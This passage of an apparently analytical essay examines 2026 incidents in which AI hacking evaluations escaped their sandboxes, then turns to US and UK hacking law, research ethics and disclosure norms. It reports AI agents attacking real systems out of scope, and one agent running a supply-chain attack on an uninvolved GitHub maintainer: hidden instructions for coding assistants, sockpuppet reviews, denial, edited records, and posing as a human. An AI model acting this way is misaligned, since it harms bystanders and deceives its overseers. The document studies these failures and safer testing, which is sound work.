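The instruction is harder to interpret. According to Irregular, the attacking model received the target's name and internal addresses. That is compatible with Anthropic's report that its prompts set no scope, because telling the model where the target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. A security professional would, by custom, treat any address not on the list as off limits, but the prompt didn't state that rule, and the name it gave fit the real company about as well as the fictional one.

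To find out what the model believed, Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at various points and questioned it. 89 percent of the time, the model answered that the company was real, and 75 percent of the time, that it had authorization. When they asked who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had none. Leading questions can produce such answers, and Anthropic warns that its models' replies changed with the wording of the questions.

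The researchers got better evidence by editing the transcript and letting the model continue. With the transcript unchanged, the model took some action against the real site in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and nearly all of those actions were reading rather than tampering. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. So plain statements about permission affected this model much more than proof that the target was real, which had hardly any effect.

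Unlike the Iowa deputies, these models could not phone anyone. The nearest equivalent in a test of this kind is a command that ends the task, which is what failed in January. When Anthropic added such a command to the research model's instructions and promised no penalty for using it, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This precaution takes little effort, and any penetration tester would have expected something like it.

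### What "no internet access" leaves open

"You do not have internet access" is a factual claim, and in these tests it was false. BTW Media called it "a wall that the network had not built". A model that reads this claim and then reaches a website can conclude either that the claim is wrong or that the website isn't really on the internet. Mythos 5 and the research model concluded that the websites were fake. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise was part of the exercise.

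"You should not access the internet" is a rule, and it still applies if the network turns out to be open. Similarly, an employee who was told to stay out of the server room breaks that instruction by walking through an unlocked door, while one who was told only that the room is locked breaks no instruction by doing so.

A model may still decide that the internet it has found is a replica and that the rule doesn't cover replicas. A proper scope avoids this problem by listing the permitted addresses and excluding all others, real or fake. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained what was in and out of scope.

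Anthropic's later experiments give some reason for doubt. Researchers inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of the runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. These rates are probably too high, because the software running the exercises was designed to provoke bad behavior and the models usually wrote that they thought the setting was fake.

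AISI's tests in July had a similar gap, even though the institute wrote a scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But AISI never told the agents how they were allowed to use their internet access.

A written scope is still worth having, even for a model that may ignore it, because it records what the tester permitted. An investigator can then tell whether the model ignored its instructions or the prompt was carelessly written, which nobody can quite do in the Irregular cases.

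### The Morris worm

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. It could enter a machine through a flaw in a mail program or a user-lookup program, by guessing passwords, or by exploiting arrangements under which one computer trusted another's users. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, Morris wanted only to gauge the scale of the network. The appeals court that later heard the case described his aim as showing how poor network security was.

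The worm checked each computer it reached for a running copy of itself, and if it found one, it usually didn't add another. But an administrator could have defeated it by making a computer always report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same machine. A computer that reported a copy 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies, each using processing time and looking for more machines. When Morris realized what was happening, a friend at Harvard helped him send an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was too clogged for the message to arrive in time. Sites each spent from $200 to more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

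A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had not proved he intended to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under the law at the time, prosecutors had to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorization and that damage resulted, but not that he intended the damage. Morris also argued that because he had accounts at several universities, he had at most exceeded his authorization. The judges answered that he had not used the mail and lookup programs for anything like their intended function, and that he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

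### Testing the case against the labs

Congress has amended the CFAA several times since, but its main hacking offenses still require intentional access to a protected computer without authorization. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Through such access, obtaining information is one offense and causing damage is another, with a heavier penalty if the damage was reckless.

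Someone plainly gained access to Hugging Face's servers and the companies' websites, but a prosecutor has to say who. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the judges held that "whoever" in the statute means a person, so the assistant could not count as the one accessing Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court decided that when a user gives the agent a task on Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

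AI companies welcomed a ruling that may protect them when customers misuse their products. It protects them much less in their own evaluations, where there is no customer. OpenAI set the task for its agents and ran them, so if anyone was the user, it was OpenAI. At Irregular, Anthropic supplied the model and a prompt and Irregular supplied the environment, so either could be called the user. Even if these testers count as users, they differ from a shopper who asks an assistant to go to Amazon, because none of them asked a model to go to the victim's site. The court was ruling only on whether Amazon was likely to win and, as ZwillGen reports, noted that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

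**Lack of authorization** is the easiest element to prove. The legal news site Above the Law says OpenAI's models "definitely" lacked authorization, and their use of stolen credentials leaves little room for argument. Some of the Irregular incidents are slightly less clear because the models exploited pages that required no password. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit doubted that anyone can access a public web page "without authorization" in the statute's sense. A defense lawyer might try that argument for a page left open by mistake, but it would not cover guessing passwords, injecting database commands or deleting a stranger's account.

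Above the Law thinks the intent element is also met, because the models deliberately tried to get into Hugging Face. That may be a fair description of the models, but a prosecutor has to prove a defendant's intent, and on the Ninth Circuit's reading a model can't be a defendant. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters.

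The prosecutor would therefore need a person, or a company acting through people, who intended the access. Morris intended it. He wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, but misjudged how many copies would follow. The testers at OpenAI and Irregular intended their models to attack machines they had set up for the purpose. The best answer to Schneier's question is that their models entered other people's computers by accident.

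Testers who send an agent against their own server intend nothing unlawful, so they have no guilty intent for the law to transfer to another victim. A prosecutor might argue that they did intend an attack, and that the law often transfers intent between victims, as when a gunman aims at one person and hits someone else. But the gunman's aim was already criminal.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more risk for the labs. They argue that running a strong hacking model with its safeguards off, in an environment with some connection to the outside, could amount to reckless disregard of a known danger, and they point to the offense of recklessly causing damage. But recklessness in that offense applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Neither precedent they cite supports liability without intentional access.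 Besides Morris, they cite a suit against Porsche over a software update that damaged a car's system, but Porsche had sent that update to the car deliberately.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) offers prosecutors a more promising way to prove knowledge. It distinguishes three users: one who tells an agent to hack a victim and is plainly liable, one who gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, and one whose agent does something nobody could have expected. A court might find that the second user had knowledge under the doctrine of willful blindness, which covers people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. Earlier warnings would count against the company.

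The Irregular tests seem to have had vague instructions, but nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic or Irregular suspected an open connection and chose not to look. OpenAI is more legally exposed, because its staff restarted their evaluations on July 7 knowing that agents had broken into the package server. But they had also tried to repair the server, which people who are avoiding the truth don't usually do, and a prosecutor would struggle to present their bad repair as an intentional break-in. The next lab to run such a test without checking its network will find it harder to defend itself, because it can't claim to be surprised.

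In June 2026, before any of this became public, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. Alston & Bird note that the order does not widen the CFAA.

### The argument for negligence

Negligence law seems a better fit, because it doesn't require intent. A victim who sues has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused harm.

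In the Irregular cases, a failure of care would be fairly easy to show. Anthropic itself lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), counts cutting off internet access among "basic control measures". A California law largely prevents a lab from arguing in its defense that the model's own decisions broke the chain of causation. As Alston & Bird describe it, the law stops defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

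A hacked company may have trouble recovering its losses from a lab, because American courts are reluctant to make one stranger compensate another for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. Most of the company's loss is of this kind, since it comes from investigating and cleaning up. The company's own weak security could also reduce any award. Where a model read a few hundred rows of a database, the cost may be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the threat of one won't do much to make labs careful.

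Victims can also sue under the CFAA, where investigation costs do count as losses. But they have to prove a violation, including intentional access, and Congress expressly ruled out CFAA suits over the negligent design of software. So if a model hacks a company by accident, a CFAA claim would cover the company's losses but requires intent, while a negligence claim requires only carelessness but may not cover them.

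### British law

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access to the program or data and lacks the consent of someone who is. To commit the basic offense, a person must intend to gain access to some program or data and must know at the time that the access is unauthorized. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, so it is no defense that the hacker didn't care whose machine it was.

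A tester who believes that the network is closed does not know that the access is unauthorized. The Act also makes it an offense to recklessly impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap here and raises the question of whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm by hacking.

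Such an offense would fit the summer's incidents better than any current law in either country, but it would be hard to draft. Security researchers routinely publish tools that can do damage if used carelessly, and a loosely worded law would apply to those researchers too. The statute they already work under has no general defense for research in the public interest, though in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one.

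### The good-faith research policy

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

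A capability evaluation that spreads beyond its test environment doesn't fit the definition well, because the testers are studying what the model can do, not the victim's security. A prosecutor also won't readily accept that a test with no working barrier to the internet was "designed to avoid harm". Labs could argue, probably correctly, that measuring a model's hacking skill protects everyone in the long run, but the policy is about people who look for flaws in a system to get them fixed.

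Another part of the same policy would help the labs more. Before charging someone with unauthorized access, prosecutors must be satisfied that nobody with the power to grant permission had granted it, and that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew until late July that the machines were online.

The policy gives nobody a legal right, so it offers only limited protection to outsiders who test AI products without an invitation. A company can still sue them, and state prosecutors can ignore the policy. The Coalfire testers were charged with burglary under Iowa law, so a federal policy on computer crime would not have protected them.

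## Testing on live systems and on people who did not agree to it

Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding, and OpenAI's because of flaws in a package server, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Testers who do this can't blame a failed barrier. They need a reason why the experiment requires a live system (one in real use rather than a copy built for testing) and a way to protect its users. Two groups of academics, one working on software security and the other on AI persuasion, had already experimented on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

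### A bug fix from a stranger

From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models, to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag from the last. Each agent worked from a virtual machine stocked with hacking tools and could download more from the open internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents used that connection to take actions AISI had not approved. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

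In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding describes the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words associated with the fictional range. Coincidental matches led it to two developers and their project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Neither the developers nor the project had any connection with the test. The agent concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically download the project's next release, so it decided to get malicious code into that release. Security people call this a supply-chain attack because it targets a product that the victim already trusts.

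The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse. It looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden code that would download and run another program. The agent also planted instructions for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to download and run a script. It put them in a bug report, inside a comment that people viewing the page would not see but AI coding assistants might read.

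Another GitHub user grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer that it was malware. The agent could briefly run commands inside the container. The agent then denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also used the first account to thank the second for checking. Willison (2026) reproduces the model's summarized reasoning, which includes a plan to delay the second account's comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

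The agent also sent five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malicious code, and it used the other three to urge the maintainer to accept the change. As its story became less believable, it edited its earlier posts, rewrote the record of its code changes and claimed the malware was an accident of development. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

Some of the other runs affected each other. One Mythos 5 agent left an access token for its GitHub account in a public file. Agents in separate runs found the token, took over the account and left instructions there for one another. The agent that left the token also got its code to run in at least 53 containers belonging to GitHub's automatic update service, though AISI found no sign that this compromised GitHub itself. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed, posing as a human. GPT-5.6 Sol used the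 abandoned token too. Its other action, according to OpenAI, was to put a server holding attack code on the public internet, but the setup didn't work.

AISI says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. That is probably right if harm means stolen data or damaged systems. But a maintainer and at least one bystander spent time fending off an attack from a government test, and the bystander ran the attacker's code. AISI also acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

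*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the summer's incidents, argues that an agent should be judged by the means it uses rather than by the outcome, because nobody knows the outcome while there is still time to prevent it. It cites this case as one where the means were bad and only a maintainer's refusal kept the outcome harmless.

### AISI's account of the causes

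AISI's basic explanation is that the deception was a by-product of the agents' persistence in trying to finish the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The task was also hard, and a mistake by AISI sometimes made it look impossible. According to Gooding, the prompt in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs declared the intended way into the network out of scope.

Lemieux and Abouzeid connect this with sociologist Robert Merton's theory that people under pressure to reach a goal will find other ways to reach it if they can't use legitimate ones. The theory fits those two runs, but AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

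The remaining causes are decisions AISI made. It gave the agents open internet access without telling them how they could use it, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of July 28, after the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped everything within about an hour. An agent that had kept to ordinary web traffic might have continued longer.

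AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had reason to do so by July 21, four days before the runs began, when it reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no classifiers attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute reacted similarly in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Both reactions are a little hasty, because most of the runs stayed within the test despite the open connection, and five of the seven models never left it, although some of those may simply have been less capable.

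A kinder explanation is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. In its reasoning it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took a summary of the run from just before the malicious pull request and added evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue from there, with a simulator supplying GitHub's replies.

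After about four such edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet after 16 edits it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. About 90 percent of its answers cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, which shows only that the maintainer used an AI assistant. In 12 percent, the date, 2026, was given as a sign that the model's environment was artificial. Another reason, found in 17 percent, relied on the rule against testing on strangers. Because a proper exercise would never have players attack an uninvolved third party, these answers concluded that the maintainer had to be part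 of the game.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because all the invalid arguments they found supported carrying on. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from simulations and from the model's own statements, which may not reflect how it reaches its decisions. METR has not yet completed an independent review. But whatever the explanation, testers can't trust a model like this to notice when it has left the test.

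### The argument for connected tests

People who want to connect hacking tests to the internet generally argue that someone has to find out what a dangerous model can do before criminals do, that a sealed test makes the model look weaker than it is, and that testers can keep the possible harm from a connected test within acceptable bounds. If all three claims are true, testers should connect at least some of their tests.

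Dan Lahav of Irregular told Insurance Journal that testers share "an obligation" to find out what the models can do, and that a good benchmark has to come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He favors controlled access, which depends on someone being able to enforce the controls.

TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Irregular has a stake in the debate, since its misconfigurations let models onto the internet. The company also sells evaluations, so it stands to gain if clients want more realistic ones, and its accidents would look less embarrassing if connecting sandboxes to the internet were routine. These interests don't make Lahav wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another organization that studies AI models, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought purpose-built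 monitoring should have been running from the start.

The need to measure what these models can do is widely accepted, but it doesn't justify every test. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 in June. The comparison may well have been useful, since a badly calibrated range gives misleading results for years. Still, before putting strangers at risk, a tester should be able to name a decision that depends on the result and explain why a safer test wouldn't inform it.

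The claim that isolation understates a model's abilities is partly true. Human attackers look things up, download tools and trick people, and a sealed model can do none of these unless the tester provides substitutes. Tools are easy to provide, because the tester can put copies inside the sandbox. An open connection can also make a test less informative, because the model can search for the answers or do things the test doesn't measure. Manipulating a stranger on GitHub, however skillfully, brought Mythos 5 no closer to breaking into AISI's range, which was what the exercise measured. Isolation does hide a model's skill at deceiving people, but measuring that skill requires people who have agreed to be deceived, and open internet access doesn't provide them.

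The weakest claim in July was that testers could limit the harm, because AISI had set hardly any limits. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring alone may not be enough. OpenAI now aims to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes when a model does something worrying, but an agent can send many emails in that time. If an agent might write to a real person, the control has to work before the message is sent.

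Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, is more fatalistic. He argues that "We can't put this genie back in the box", since these models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not. That is a reason to expect more accidents, but it doesn't justify permitting more connections. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne warned in the same debate that there may be victims nobody knows about. If so, testers can hardly promise to keep the harm small.

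### Between an open connection and none

A tester can let some traffic out and block the rest, as malware researchers did when they diverted a bot's spam to a decoy and let through only its requests for instructions. With a hacking agent, a tester might allow downloads from a fixed list of sites but block anything that would post a comment, send an email or open an account. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes the open connection in this one harder to defend. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has since tightened its internet controls.

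Filters fail too, and OpenAI's package server was a narrow opening of this kind. A tester therefore also needs a way to shut down the test if the filter fails. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organizations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Researchers can also simulate the internet. For a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 invented scenarios in which another AI model played the outside world. Each agent received a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. AISI had learned of this behavior from a real accident,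 but the simulation let it compare eight models in hundreds of runs without affecting any real outsiders.

The simulations have a serious weakness, though, because models can recognize them. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's newest models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether the models have improved or learned to recognize the test. These findings are the best evidence for Lahav's view that tests need to be realistic, and the problem will probably get worse as models become more perceptive.

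A third arrangement would use real websites and real people, all with permission. A tester could set up its own project on GitHub, with GitHub's agreement, and pay programmers to maintain it after telling them that some contributors would be hostile. This would be slower and more expensive than leaving the network open, but the tester would learn much more about a model's ability to persuade people than it would from a chance encounter with one suspicious maintainer.

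A tester can reasonably connect a model to part of the real internet when a copy would not be adequate, provided that a filter the model can't alter limits what gets out and that the people and companies it will contact have agreed. Letting an agent with its safeguards off write to anyone it likes is much harder to justify.

### Hypocrite commits

Six years earlier, in August 2020, security researchers at the University of Minnesota had run a supply-chain experiment on real maintainers. Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student, and Kangjie Lu, Wu's adviser, wanted to find out whether a contributor could deliberately slip flaws into open-source software. They chose the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone.

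Wu and Lu noticed that some code was one step away from being vulnerable. For example, it might release a piece of memory, which was safe as long as nothing used that memory again, and a small change elsewhere could add such a use. They called this kind of change a "hypocrite commit" because it fixed a minor problem while quietly creating a serious one. They reported emailing three of them to kernel maintainers under false names.

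As a precaution, the researchers planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a change, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and supply a correct one. By their account, none of the flawed patches got beyond email. They had not asked an ethics board beforehand, because they didn't think they were doing research on humans. After critics objected to a summary of the paper that November, the researchers applied to the university's review board, which agreed with them and exempted the study. They argued that they were studying how a community handles patches, not how individuals behave.

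The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper for 2021. The main outcry came that April, when another of Lu's students sent the kernel developers some patches of little value. The student said they came from a new bug-finding tool, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, suspected another experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," Kroah-Hartman wrote, and announced a ban on contributions from the whole university.

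The university's computer science department suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper. Volunteers then had to recheck 435 earlier contributions from the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair, and most of the rest no longer mattered. The flaws looked like ordinary mistakes made in good faith. An advisory board of kernel developers concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the experiment, a less alarming result than the paper had suggested.

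Warning the maintainers would have skewed Wu and Lu's results, because people who expect a trick read more carefully than usual. Penetration testers have the same problem and solve it by getting permission from someone in charge and not telling the rest of the staff. Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission in the same way. In 2022 the kernel developers went further and told researchers, in a new page of the kernel's documentation, to get explicit agreement from the individual developers they want to study.

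### Machine-written arguments on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary members. The forum's moderators, who had not known about the experiment, later counted 1,783 of these comments.

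The researchers compared three kinds of comment: generic ones, ones that imitated the style of comments that had earned deltas, and personalized ones. To personalize a comment, a model first read the poster's history and guessed the person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. In their draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

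In some comments, the AI claimed an identity that made it more persuasive, writing as a male survivor of rape, a counselor for abuse victims and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, so a person had approved each of these. They also told one of their models, in its instructions, that the users had consented to the study, which was untrue. The testers at Irregular had also told a model something false about its situation, but in Zurich the people who wrote the prompt must have known it was false.

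The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, which forbid undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the forum's rules. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalized arguments after the review without consulting the committee again.

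When the researchers finally told the moderators, they explained that a realistic test of AI persuasion needed people who didn't know about it. This is Lahav's argument about realism, applied to people instead of networks. The moderators informed the forum in April 2025 and replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone. It had taken posts from the same forum, had its models write replies in private and asked human evaluators how persuasive they were. That is a weaker measurement, since the evaluators had no stake in the opinions being challenged, but it didn't require an AI to pose as a rape survivor to people who thought they were talking to a real one.

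The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised a stricter review process.

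### Applying the Menlo Report

Security researchers already had a code for such cases. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and others had written as a guide to ethical research on computers and networks. The report adapts three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules for medical and behavioral research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

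Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Dittrich and Kenneally also wanted researchers to consider people who are affected by a study but aren't its subjects, because research on a computer system often reaches the people behind it. Wu and Lu said they were studying a process, but that is hard to defend under this principle because the process consisted of maintainers reading their email. The Zurich researchers did worst by this standard, because they profiled people without asking and then lied to them about painful subjects. AISI did not intend to involve anyone, but under the Menlo Report it should still have asked whom an agent with an open connection might reach.

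Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits, keeping the harms low and preparing to repair any that occur. Wu and Lu did better at this than AISI. They knew exactly what each patch would do and had a plan for withdrawing it before anyone used it. AISI had no comparable plan for malicious code in a public project, because it hadn't foreseen any. When it found the code, it quickly stopped the runs and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The Zurich researchers checked every comment for harm, which should have been an effective precaution, but they seem to have misjudged what would upset people.

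Justice concerns who carries the burden of research and who benefits from it. The kernel maintainers and Reddit's moderators had to clean up after experiments that would have advanced other people's careers. Nobody had even selected the two developers in the AISI case. They were in the experiment because their project happened to match some words in a made-up scenario. The public may gain from what AISI learned, but that doesn't explain why these two people should have carried the burden.

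Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check whether their work is legal, be open about their methods and answer for what they do. Undisclosed AI comments broke the forum's rules, and GitHub has confirmed that AISI's agents violated its terms of service. AISI published its own account a week after discovering the problem, but the quality of that account should be judged by the rules on disclosing accidents. Wu and Lu answered their critics under their own names, while the Zurich researchers remained anonymous, which made it difficult to hold them accountable.

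Security researchers had a code of ethics, the Menlo Report, but some still broke it. Wu and Lu worked in the field that had produced the report, and reviewers at one of the field's best conferences accepted their paper. In 2012, the year the report appeared, an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 poorly protected devices and used them to scan the entire internet. The data were so good that other researchers wanted to use them.

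In 2015 a leading networking conference published a study of censorship called Encore. Web pages in the study made visitors' browsers request sites that might be blocked in their countries, usually without the visitors' knowledge. The program committee printed a statement of its ethical concerns at the top of the paper. University review boards had decided that Encore, like the Minnesota study, wasn't research on human subjects.

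Security researchers have also run deceptive experiments with better safeguards. In 2005, a team at Indiana University sent students emails that appeared to come from their friends and led them to a page asking for their university password. About 72 percent entered it, compared with 16 percent of students who got the same message from a stranger. The ethics board had approved the deception in advance and waived consent. The researchers told everyone afterwards and gave them a place to complain, but some students were still furious.

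The Indiana board could judge the plan because it knew who would receive an email, what the email would say and what would happen to the passwords. A board reviewing AISI's plan in July would have seen that a program would attack three simulated networks and that no people would be involved.

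## Disclosing flaws: private reports, deadlines and open publication

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually first tell the people who can fix it, then publish once they have fixed it or taken too long. The field calls this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and settled on it after years of arguing about secrecy. Machine learning researchers have mostly published their findings straight away.

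### How a private report becomes public

CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon that DARPA funded after the Morris worm, still handles reports of security flaws. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a process in which the finder of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

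The finder first sends the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the software) enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it, and writes and tests a fix. Both sides keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. The vendor then releases the fix and urges customers to install it, and the finder publishes the technical details and receives credit for the discovery. The flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalog so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

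When a vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the staff check the report and may decline it, for instance because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept it, they try to contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt. Before then, they may tell trusted people who can help, including operators of critical infrastructure that the flaw puts at risk.

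### The quarrel over secrecy

This argument is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked England's most admired locks in London, and people complained that he was teaching burglars. A book on locks that drew on his work replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

In its early years CERT/CC generally kept a flaw private until the vendor had a fix, which gave slow vendors no reason to hurry. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted full details of flaws, often with a working exploit. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that vendors ignored private reports because customers couldn't complain about flaws they didn't know about. They also thought administrators had a right to know what was wrong with their machines.

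Vendors disagreed. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed published exploits for a series of worms, including Code Red, and called such publication "information anarchy". The exploits did save the worm writers a lot of work. But Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Code Red used about a month before the worm spread, and hundreds of thousands of machines still didn't have it. Neither secrecy nor publication would have protected those machines unless their owners installed the fix.

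The compromise was to give vendors a deadline. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every flaw after 45 days, with or without a fix. This guaranteed the publication that full-disclosure advocates wanted, but gave vendors time to work on a fix first. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits.

### Today's deadlines

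CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for publication. CERT/CC may publish sooner if criminals are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. It also doesn't favor waiting until a fix exists, because finders who see no prospect of publication tend to publish by themselves to force the vendor to act.

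Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, has had a 90-day disclosure deadline since 2014 and has enforced it against large companies. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Project Zero soon added a grace period for vendors that were close to releasing a fix.

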